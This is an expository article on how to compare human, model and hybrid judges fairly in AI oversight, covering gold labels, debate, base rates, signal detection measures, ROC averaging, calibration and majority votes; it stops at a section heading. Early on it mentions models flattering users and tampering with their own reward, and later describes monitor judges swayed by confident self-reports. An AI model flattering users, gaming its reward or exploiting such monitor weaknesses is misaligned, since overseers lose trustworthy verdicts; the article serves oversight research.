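# Fair comparisons of human, model and hybrid judges in AI oversight

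## What judges do in AI oversight and what a fair comparison must hold equal

AI oversight means checking what AI systems write and do so that people can correct, restrict or decline to use those systems. Much of it consists of giving verdicts on single items, such as whether an answer is true, whether code does what the user asked, or whether an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) broke a rule. A judge is the person, AI model or hybrid that gives the verdict. A hybrid is a procedure that combines human and model judgments into one verdict. Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind researchers to build better judges, uses "judge" in the same broad sense.

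Developers need verdicts to train a model, to evaluate it once it is finished, and to monitor it in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely, so a judge who approves fluent falsehoods causes the model to produce more of them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) raises a worse possibility, citing earlier experiments which found that models can go from simple exploits of a bad training signal, such as flattering the user, to tampering with their own reward. In evaluation, developers count verdicts to decide whether a model is accurate or safe enough to release. For monitoring, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that reads the sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents after they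 end and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers.

### Scoring a judge against gold labels

Researchers usually validate a judge by counting how often its verdicts match the gold labels, which are the answers they treat as correct. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Careful human raters had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The people being tested as judges could also answer "unsupported" or "disputed", which counted as inaccurate, or "can't confidently assess", which counted as a mistake. Counting that last answer as a mistake is a decision about fairness, because a judge who admits to not knowing then scores worse, on average, than one who guesses at random.

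Gold labels often come from people too, and the labels can be wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people items from nine AI benchmarks, and their answers matched the benchmark's label in only 69.7% of trials. One benchmark labeled the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants gave it an average supportiveness rating of 69 on a 100-point scale. The tasks concerned morals, humor and social life, where people can be expected to disagree, so the figure does not apply to checking a date or a sum.

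Where no outside answer exists, researchers often pool several people's ratings and use the median as the label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that studies of models that judge software usually compare the model with this median but compare people with one another. This gives the model an unfair advantage, because pooling removes much of the individual noise and makes the median easier to agree with. He and colleagues instead held out each human rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the others. On three benchmarks, the best model judges from the original studies then scored below people overall. On the code summaries that people disputed most, a held-out human put in the model's place seemed to outperform people just as GPT-4-turbo had.

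Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) also stress in *LLJ Cards*, a set of reporting guidelines for model judges, that matching the labels is only part of validity. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that high agreement does not establish that people and models are rating the same thing. A judge that merely prefers longer answers will agree with people when the better answers are longer, but will misjudge bad answers that are long.

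### Debate, consultancy, assistance and routing

Oversight becomes difficult when the judge has less knowledge than the system under review. Several protocols are meant to compensate for this gap, and examples are the easiest way to tell them apart.

Suppose a judge has to decide who stole a letter in a long story it has not read. In a debate, one model argues that the brother took it, another argues that the servant did, and the judge picks a side. Kenton and colleagues let their debaters quote from the text and gave the judge a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was real. In consultancy, the judge hears only one model and can question it before deciding. The experimenter randomly assigns that model one of the two answers, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. The unaided baseline is the same judge's accuracy with no help, which is needed to tell whether either protocol improved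 it.

Consultancy resembles ordinary use more than debate does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But the coin flip makes the protocol harsher than ordinary use, since a capable model free to choose its side would argue for the right answer more than half the time on many questions. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate.

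The other two arrangements are hybrids. With assistance, a person sees a model's output before giving a verdict. For example, a rater checking the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" might see search results that a model has collected. With routing, the person and the model work separately, and a rule decides whose verdict to use for each item. If the model rates one sentence with 95% confidence and another with 55%, a router with a 62% cutoff keeps the model's verdict on the first and sends the second to a person.

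### The four outcomes of a verdict

Take 100 answers, of which 20 contain a fault. The share of faulty items, here 20%, is the base rate. A judge who either flags an answer or lets it pass can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Faulty answers (20) | Sound answers (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 15 true positives | 8 false positives |
| Judge passes | 5 false negatives | 72 true negatives |

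The true positive rate is the share of faulty items that the judge flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the judge flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all items that the judge gets right, here 15 faulty and 72 sound items out of 100, or 87%.

A more lenient judge might flag 8 of the faulty answers and only one of the sound ones. That judge is also right 87 times, but misses 12 faults where the other missed 5. The lenient judge is much worse as a monitor meant to catch sabotage, but may be the better choice as a filter if an engineer must spend an afternoon on each alarm. Accuracy also weights performance on faulty and sound answers by how common each is, so two judges can swap ranks when faults become rarer or more common.

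### Better at what?

"Which judge is better?" can mean several things, and an experiment that settles one of them may be useless for another.

An organization handing over a checking job wants to know which judge will be more accurate in deployment. To find out, it should test the judges on the same items, in the mix the job will bring, and score them against the same gold labels. Working conditions should match the job, even if they differ between judges. If the model will have a search engine and the rater will have four minutes and a style guide, they should have the same in the test. Even the mix of items can depend on the judge. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) shows that a model which beats another on every fixed set of questions can still do worse in use, because people decide what to send it based on what they believe it can do. If people and models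 will work together, they also have to be tested as a team. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that solo tests and team tests answer different questions, and that the field often treats the solo test as the only one worth running.

Comparing how much judges learn from a protocol requires their scores from before it as well as after. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges gave a verdict on a scientific or technological claim, read a debate about it, and gave a verdict again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among models that had received no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. People gained the most percentage points, although both models finished well ahead of them.

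Comparing gains in points may also be unfair, because GPT-5.2 had little room to improve. Its net gain was 37% of its initial errors, compared with 28% for the human participants. The humans started low partly because the experimenters arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic. A fair test of learning therefore needs judges who start at the same level, or at least a measured starting point for each. Carro and colleagues also tried to equalize starting points, by instructing models to hold true or false beliefs before the debate.

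The remaining practical question is which judge is better per dollar or per hour, and answering it requires equal budgets. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people completed about 25 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. The study collected on average 5.5 usable ratings per sentence, so a majority vote took about 13 minutes of human labor. The model's verdict was also a majority vote, over as many as 50 samples. Comparing it with one person's rating may be reasonable if the model's verdict costs less, but readers need both costs to tell. Chehbouni and colleagues ask researchers to report what a model judge costs in fees and in computation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* derives how many expert ratings and how many model ratings to buy, given how well one predicts the other.

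### Performance and competence

Researchers may also want to know which judge has the better underlying ability, regardless of scores on a particular test. Cognitive scientists, drawing on Noam Chomsky's linguistics, distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor motor control hides their knowledge of gravity.

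Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair", and describes three ways to make them so. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, for instance by passing its images through a simulated retina. They can put the machine's limits on people. For example, some image-recognition networks label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", and people tend to agree with this seemingly absurd label when they have to choose from the network's own list. Researchers can also give each side its own version of the task. If a gap remains after all this, it is more likely to be real. Firestone gives the example of a set of image networks that had a million training examples and still barely beat chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, while people needed six examples.

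Neglecting the distinction can make either people or models look better than they are. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at sentences with deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) gives an example of the opposite mistake, overrating the models. Models had scored above 90% on a test of everyday knowledge in which the reader works out what a pronoun refers to. They still beat chance after researchers deleted the part of the sentence needed to infer the answer, so they were getting some answers from word associations.

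Ivanova's default is to give both sides identical conditions and to justify and report any departure. Millière and Rathkopf instead ask that both sides face similar burdens. On their account, forbidding a model to write out intermediate steps is like making a student do a long calculation without paper, even if the human participants had no paper either. Ivanova's rule is easier for outsiders to check, while the rule of equal burdens comes closer to measuring ability but lets an experimenter explain away any unwelcome result by finding one more obstacle to remove. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* offers a useful corrective by applying the same suspicion to the human score, which researchers often imagine as that of an alert expert on a good day.

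However, an organization choosing a judge needs to know how accurate its verdicts will be in practice. If raters are tired and untrained on the job, their accuracy under those conditions is what matters, even if they could have done better. Firestone would not object, having distinguished the engineering goal of building capable machines from the question of how alike two minds are. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that their advice on testing for human-like intelligence may not apply when the aim is superhuman results.

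The reply is right as long as the job stays the same as in the test, but the job often changes. Some obstacles, such as a confusing prompt or a lack of practice, are easy to remove, and in the Google DeepMind study the gap between people and the model shrank as the raters gained experience. Training also changes the job, because it pushes a model toward whatever its judge approves, so the judge soon faces items unlike those in the test. A judge that scored well by using a shortcut is then likely to do badly on them. Competence therefore matters to a buyer because it helps predict performance under conditions that nobody has tested yet.

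### The experimenter's choices

Whichever question a study asks, the people running it have to settle the following, and each decision can move the result.

- They choose the items, and with them the base rate.
- They fix a threshold, the level of suspicion at which a pass becomes a flag, or they leave each judge to find its own.
- They decide whether a judge's stated confidence counts for anything, for example in weighting votes or in routing items.
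- They set how much time each judge gets, and which tools, instructions and practice come with it.
- They recruit the human judges, who may be crowd workers, trained raters or specialists, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks them to state how many people took part, with what qualifications, and how they found them.
- They choose whether to score single verdicts, an average over judges or a majority vote, and whether to do the same for people and models.

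## The arithmetic of base rates and thresholds

Suppose a company is choosing who will check its AI system's answers. A human reviewer flags 60% of faulty answers and 5% of sound ones. A model flags 90% of faulty answers and 20% of sound ones. Which of them is more accurate depends on how many of the answers are faulty, because

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate).

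Suppose a test set has 2,000 answers, half of them faulty. A human judge classifies 600 of the faulty answers and 950 of the sound ones correctly, for an accuracy of 77.5%. A model classifies 900 and 800 correctly, for 85%. If only 5% of the answers were faulty, the set would have 100 faulty answers and 1,900 sound ones. With the same accuracy on each type of answer as before, the human would classify 60 faulty answers and 1,805 sound ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 93.25%. The model would classify 90 and 1,520 correctly, for 80.5%, which moves it from 7.5 points ahead of the human to almost 13 points behind.

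The human and the model are equally accurate overall when a third of the answers are faulty. The model is 30 points more accurate than the human on faulty answers and 15 points less accurate on sound ones, so the differences cancel when sound answers are twice as common as faulty ones.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound items ideal for measuring a judge precisely. But if faults are rare in deployment, plain accuracy on a balanced set unduly favors the judge that flags more readily, which here is the model. If the human raters flagged more readily than the model, the same test set would favor them instead.

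At a 5% base rate, a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate, better than either candidate, yet finds no faults. Precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, is undefined for that judge because it has no flags, but precision also changes with the base rate. On the balanced set it is 92% for the human and 82% for the model. At a 5% base rate, 60 of the human's 155 flags are correct (39%), and 90 of the model's 470 (19%). An engineer checking the model's flags would open about four sound answers for every faulty one.

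This arithmetic assumes that each judge's two rates stay the same as faults become rarer. That is doubtful for people, who tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

### What each mistake costs

Accuracy counts a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that it is a special case of a more general quantity, expected cost:

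expected cost per item = base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm.

They object that few real decisions fit the special case. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health, and accuracy was still the most common metric for yes/no classifiers at two of the three.

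In the company's 2,000 answers at a 5% base rate, the human misses 40 faults and raises 95 false alarms, while the model misses 10 and raises 380. Choosing the model avoids 30 misses but adds 285 false alarms, so it is the better judge if a miss does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a wrong date in a trivia answer probably does less harm than that, and missing a backdoor in production code far more. The break-even ratio falls to 0.5 when half the answers are faulty and rises to 49.5 when 1% are.

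Flagging nothing and flagging everything are also options, and they belong in the comparison. At a 5% base rate the cheapest choice is:

| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Cheapest judge |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 | Flag nothing |
| 1.6 to 9.5 | The human |
| 9.5 to 152 | The model |
| More than 152 | Flag everything |

*Human Versus Machine* (2021), a paper on comparing doctors with models, recommends such tables, which it calls dominance tables. Its worked example compares two models with 15 specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease. One of the models is the best choice for screening the population if false positives and false negatives are given equal weight. For people who screen positive, the example assumes that 41% have the disease and gives a false positive five times the weight of a false negative. Under those assumptions, one of the specialists is the best choice. The same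 set of results can therefore support using a model for screening and a specialist for follow-up in the same clinic.

The method is appealing because it takes each judge exactly as measured. But as the paper concedes, it does not yet account for sampling error, so a judge can "dominate" a range of costs by luck. The company's table is also limited because it evaluates the model at only one threshold, though changing that threshold may cost nothing.

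### Separating the threshold from discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to compare the two judges as if they used the same threshold. It assumes that each answer raises some level of suspicion in the judge. Faulty answers raise more on average, but the levels vary enough that some sound answers look worse than some faulty ones. The judge flags an answer when suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion.

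In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal distribution for faulty answers and another for sound ones, with the same standard deviation. Two numbers then describe the judge. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. Psychologists call it sensitivity, which invites confusion, because doctors use that word for the true positive rate. The second, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the distributions to the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

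d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64.

For the human, d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90, and c is 0.70. For the model, d′ is 1.282 + 0.842, or about 2.12, and c is −0.22. The value of c is positive when a judge is reluctant to flag and negative when a judge flags readily. The two judges therefore discriminate similarly well, but the human is much more cautious about flagging.

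Raising the model's threshold until it flags only 5% of sound answers, as the human does, changes its z for faulty answers to 2.12 − 1.645, or 0.48, which corresponds to a true positive rate of about 68%. With both judges at the same false positive rate, the model catches 68% of faults and the human 60%, so the model is more accurate at every base rate. At a base rate of 5%, the model's accuracy is 93.7% and the human's is 93.25%. The reversal in the first comparison came mainly from where the model's threshold was set.

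*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives a starker example from memory research. One participant recognizes 84% of the faces on an earlier list and wrongly "recognizes" 16% of new ones. Another recognizes 98% of the old faces but also 50% of the new. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second participant says "old" more readily. On a test with equal numbers of old and new faces, the first scores 84% and the second 74%, so someone comparing only their accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second has a worse memory.

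The two problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion has moved, and that the remedies for this would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. They also cite research in which different instructions about "reasonable doubt" changed jurors' willingness to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. A developer can move the threshold of a model that produces scores by changing one number. Moving a person's threshold takes instructions, incentives or feedback, and the result is less predictable.

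#### A criterion shift in model judges

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like a pure change of criterion in AI oversight. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and when it broke one, a review on screen always exposed the problem. The researchers varied the recommender's account of its own work, from none to a long one asserting that it had checked every requirement.

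The models rejected more recommendations when they were given a confident account. When the reviews did not state which restaurant they described, the false positive rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest one, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models caught almost every faulty recommendation throughout. Measured d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, while c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, toward rejection. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would have looked for a more capable judge, but accuracy fell because the models' threshold shifted, not because they became worse at telling good recommendations from faulty ones.

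The apparent steadiness of d′ calls for some caution. With 99% to 100% of faults caught, its value depends on a few misses and on the correction that researchers apply because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The rise in false alarms is well supported, but the test was too easy to show whether long accounts also make subtle faults harder to see.

A detailed account removed the last 1.4% of misses but added false alarms. Chen and colleagues also calculate that, on a set with equal numbers of correct and faulty recommendations, this trade-off would be justified only if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the same arithmetic, a miss would have to be about 285 times as bad if only 5% of recommendations were faulty.

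The sign of c depends on which verdict a paper counts as a "yes", which matters when comparing c between papers. Chen and colleagues count a rejection as a "yes", so a negative c indicates a suspicious judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which applies the same measures to 14 models, counts an acceptance as a "yes", so a positive c indicates a suspicious judge.

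#### If the two distributions differ in spread

The 68% figure for the model depends on the assumption that suspicion varies equally among faulty and sound answers. Testing this assumption requires graded ratings. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, yes/no verdicts cannot test it. They give only one true positive rate and one false positive rate, and many pairs of distributions fit those two numbers.

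The assumption affects the size of the model's advantage but doesn't reverse it here. If suspicion varied 25% more among faulty answers than among sound ones, the model would catch about 74% of faults at the human's false positive rate. If it varied 25% more among sound answers, the model would catch about 61%, barely ahead of the human. An experimenter who has the model's raw scores can avoid the assumption by moving the threshold on the actual data until the false positive rates match, then counting the faults caught.

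### Averaging readers who use different thresholds

Moving a judge's threshold from strict to lenient traces out the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because relaxing a strict threshold adds many true detections and few false alarms, while relaxing an already lenient one adds mostly false alarms. Because of this bend, averaging the rates of several people can mislead researchers.

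Two human readers can have the same discrimination, d′ = 2, but different thresholds. Suppose one is cautious, with a false positive rate of 2%, and catches 48% of faults, while the other flags freely, with a false positive rate of 30%, and catches 93%. Averaging their rates gives a true positive rate of 70% at a false positive rate of 16%. But a reader with d′ = 2 and a false positive rate of 16% would catch 84%. The average is 14 points below the curve both readers share, and the d′ computed from it would be 1.53 instead of 2.

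A model with d′ = 1.8 would be worse than both readers, catching 40% of faults at a false positive rate of 2% and 90% at 30%. But at 16% it would catch 79%, which puts its curve well above the averaged human point, so a paper could report that the model outperforms the average expert. *Human Versus Machine* makes the same argument in general form, with a human who is slightly better than the model at every threshold and an average that still falls below the model's curve.

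The practice is common. In a blog post, *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner cites a review in which more than 70% of medical studies comparing people with AI reported average true positive and true negative rates. The post explains a paper of the same name by Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), which takes its remedy from meta-analysis, the statistics of combining separate studies. Researchers who pool studies of one medical test face the same problem. Each study supplies a single point and the points scatter along a curve, so the researchers fit a summary ROC curve through them. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose doing the same with readers in place of studies.

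The method takes the log odds of each reader's true positive rate and true negative rate, and assumes that these pairs come from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The correlation between the two values captures the trade-off between catching faults and avoiding false alarms. The recommended version, a random-effects model, allows for real differences between readers and gives more weight to those who judged more cases.

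When Oakden-Rayner fitted such a curve to the dermatologists in a famous study of skin cancer detection, the published average lay at about the inner edge of the curve's 95% confidence region, and only four dermatologists did worse than that. The curve also shows how little a few readers can establish. For a well-known chest X-ray study with four readers, the confidence region near the average point ran from a true positive rate of about 0.3 to about 0.7. The original paper gave a much narrower interval, though for a different metric.

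The remedy depends on assumptions that an experimenter ought to check. It treats the readers as a sample from a wider population, which is hard to defend for four colleagues from one hospital. If novices flag many cases and experts flag few, a curve drawn through both groups mixes skill with caution, and it would be better to fit a separate curve to each group. Oakden-Rayner also mentions simulations in which summary curves still underestimate performance. He notes too that most studies give every reader the same cases, so the result understates how much scores would vary with other cases.

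The plain average is right only for predicting results when the company assigns each answer at random to one of the two readers. The company will then catch 70% of faults at a 16% false positive rate. The average still understates what the readers can do. The 14-point shortfall arises because they use different thresholds, and they could recover much of it by agreeing on a common one.

### A curve cannot compete with a point

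We can calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for a model that scores each answer, because the scores give the whole curve. A person's yes/no verdicts give only one point on the curve, so when papers report a human "AUROC" from such verdicts, the figure depends on an assumption about the rest of the curve.

The usual way to get an area from a single point is to draw straight lines from it to the two corners of the plot. The area is then (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) ÷ 2, which for the company's reviewer is 0.775. The model's full curve, under the normal assumptions above, has an area of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z, or about 0.93. Most of the gap comes from measuring the two judges in different ways. The curve formula would give the reviewer 0.91, and straight lines through the model's single point would give the model 0.85. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and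 AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that the area can mislead for any yes/no predictor, since it has only one threshold, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that straight lines generally underestimate discrimination.

Pooling many people's points and drawing a line around the outermost ones does not solve the problem. *Human Versus Machine* argues that professionals cluster around the threshold that suits their work, so the line has almost no data at the extremes and is too low there. People therefore lose area under the line in regions where none of them would choose to operate.

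A fairer test, which doesn't require a human curve, is to set the model's threshold so that its false positive rate equals the human's, then compare true positive rates. In the company's case, that comparison is 68% against 60%. The experimenter has to choose the threshold on separate data, because choosing it after seeing the test results gives the model a small advantage. The result also applies only at the human's false positive rate.

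Another option is to collect graded judgments from people. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses a mammography dataset in which a fine scoring scale yields a nearly complete curve for a single radiologist, with an area of 0.934. This also avoids averaging. For model judges, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) similarly collects a graded verdict from every judge and sets the threshold itself, so that all of them are compared on the same terms.

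Oakden-Rayner objects to asking doctors for such scores where they do not normally give them, because the scores tend to bunch at the ends of the scale and an unfamiliar task can change performance. This objection is fair for radiologists reading scans but weaker for raters of AI answers, who often use a graded scale already.

A third option is forced choice, in which judges see one faulty and one sound answer side by side and must pick the faulty one. This requires no threshold, and Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the share of correct picks should equal the area under the ROC curve. People and models can then be compared on one scale without confidence scores, though the task differs from checking answers one at a time.

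### Choosing a metric by the question

Which of the company's two judges performs better depends on the metric, and each metric is reasonable for some purpose. The AUROC values and the model's value at a 5% false positive rate were calculated assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

| Metric | Question it answers | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a 5% base rate | How often is the verdict right on this mix of items? | 93.25% | 80.5% |
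| Balanced accuracy | How often would it be right if faulty and sound items were equally common? | 77.5% | 85% |
| AUROC | How often does a faulty item get a higher score than a sound one? | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | How many faults does the judge catch within a fixed allowance of false alarms? | 60% | 68% |
| Expected cost at a 5% base rate, with a miss worth 20 false alarms | How much harm do the errors do in 2,000 answers, counted in false alarms? | 895 | 580 |

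Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so it does not change with the base rate. Collot and colleagues argue that developers should choose judges by it when the judge's job is to compare AI systems. If a share x of a system's answers is faulty, the judge will flag a share equal to

true positive rate × x + false positive rate × (1 − x).

When two systems differ in their fault rate x, the rates at which a judge flags their answers differ by J times as much, where J (Youden's J) is the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J. Suppose one system is faulty 5% of the time and another 15%. The human reviewer would flag 7.75% and 13.25% of their answers, a gap of 5.5 points. The model would flag 23.5% and 30.5%, a gap of 7 points. The model greatly overestimates both fault rates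 but preserves more of the difference between the systems, which is what a developer comparing them needs. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both systems, so it doesn't hold for a model that favors answers from its own family.

For other jobs the recommendation can be wrong. Collot and colleagues present two judges tested on 1,000 items, 8.3% of them violations. Judge A misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B misses 36 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%), and they call A the correct choice. But for a filter that sends every alarm to a busy engineer, B would be better unless a miss does more harm than four false alarms. Balanced accuracy, like accuracy, has a built-in weighting of misses against false alarms. It weights a miss as heavily as 11 false alarms at this base rate, and as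 heavily as 19 at a 5% base rate.

Balanced accuracy also does not separate discrimination from the threshold. Wixted's two participants have equal d′, but their balanced accuracy differs by ten points. The measure describes a judge at its current threshold, which is appropriate for a person or model whose threshold nobody intends to change.

AUROC is more useful early on, when a developer has a scoring model but has not yet picked a threshold. Its weakness is that it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, shows two ROC curves with the same area. With the false positive rate capped at 10%, one reaches a true positive rate of 80% and the other only 50%. Flores and colleagues add that the average is oddly weighted, because the weights depend on the model being evaluated. When a model's scores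 are accurate probabilities, their distribution determines how much each trade-off between misses and false alarms counts.

If reviewers have time for only a limited number of false alarms, the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is more informative. Detectors of machine-written text often have to meet such a limit. However, this measure requires a large test set. With 200 sound items, a 1% false positive rate means two false alarms, and one more or fewer can move the threshold a long way.

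Expected cost comes closest to what an organization cares about, and it can also be used to set the threshold. If a model's scores are accurate probabilities and a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, expected cost is lowest when the model flags every answer with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being faulty. But few organizations can say how costly a miss is. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging over the range of costs that seem plausible, and sometimes even a rough range is enough to choose a judge. If the company believes that a miss is between 15 and 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the model has a lower expected cost than the human at a 5% base rate throughout that range. If its range is 5 to 20, it needs to know more about its costs before it can pick a judge.

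## The arithmetic of calibration, votes, faulty labels and combined judges

A company can route items by a model's confidence only if that confidence tends to be lower when the model's verdict is wrong. This property is called discrimination. It is separate from calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that prove correct.

Three hypothetical models are each right on 700 of 1,000 items. The first attaches 70% confidence to every verdict. The second attaches 90% confidence to 500 verdicts, of which 450 are right, and 50% to the other 500, of which 250 are right. The third gives the same verdicts as the second but overstates its confidence, reporting 99% instead of 90% and 80% instead of 50%. The company can send any items it chooses to a person who is right 75% of the time on every kind of item.

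| Model's confidence | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC of confidence | Best accuracy with the person's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 90% or 50% | 0.170 | 0 | 0.74 | 82.5% |
| 99% or 80% | 0.219 | 0.195 | 0.74 | 82.5% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For expected calibration error, researchers group verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The AUROC here compares right verdicts with wrong ones, instead of faulty items with sound ones, and ties count as half.

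The model that always gives 70% is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because its confidence doesn't show which verdicts are doubtful. The company does best to use the person for every case. With the 90%-or-50% model, the company can keep the model's verdicts on the confident half, where 450 are right, and give the other half to the person, who gets 375 right. The exaggerating model allows the same split, even though it has the worst Brier score and calibration error of the three.

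Rescaling can correct the exaggeration. Platt scaling uses items with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts confidence into a probability of being right. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Either method could turn 99% into 90% and 80% into 50%. Rescaling can't help the model that always gives 70%, because equal scores stay equal. It normally preserves the order of the scores (though isotonic regression can also merge neighbors), so it doesn't improve discrimination. If the router uses a single cutoff on the model's confidence, rescaling only changes the cutoff's value. Rescaling matters more when a router compares the model's confidence with a person's, since "completely confident" on a five-point scale must first be converted into a probability.

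A single calibration curve can also hide errors that cancel out. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested human and model judges on eight safety-related datasets. Rescaling reduced the calibration error across the pooled datasets, but the error within individual datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18.

### Majority votes and shared errors

Three raters who are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, reach 84.4% by majority vote. The chance that all three are right is 0.75³, or 42.2%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 42.2%. Five such raters reach 89.6% and nine reach 95.1%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent raters are each right on 40% of some difficult kind of item, their majority vote is right on only 35%.

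Raters' errors are not independent when some items mislead everyone. Suppose that every rater gets the same 15% of items wrong and is right on 88% of the rest, which keeps individual accuracy at 75%. A majority vote of three raters then reaches 81.7% accuracy, a vote of nine reaches 84.8%, and no number of raters can exceed 85%. Nine such raters do about as well as three raters with the same individual accuracy whose errors are independent.

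Model judges seem to have many blind spots in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli converts such overlap into an effective number of votes:

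effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so those three count as 1.4.

This number describes how precisely a panel's votes estimate an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In the trap example, the nine raters count as only 1.7 votes, but their majority is as accurate as that of three independent raters. The formula is more useful for checking claims of statistical significance. On one task, Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 response pairs, with ten model votes per pair. They found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated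 every vote as a separate observation, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

Human raters share errors too. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average. If the raters' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time, but it was right only 80.6% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, well above the figure for the nine models, but this comparison favors people because the gold label was the majority verdict of the same pool of 100 annotators. A mistake that most people make therefore becomes the "correct" answer and is never counted as a shared error.

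### Fifty samples against one person

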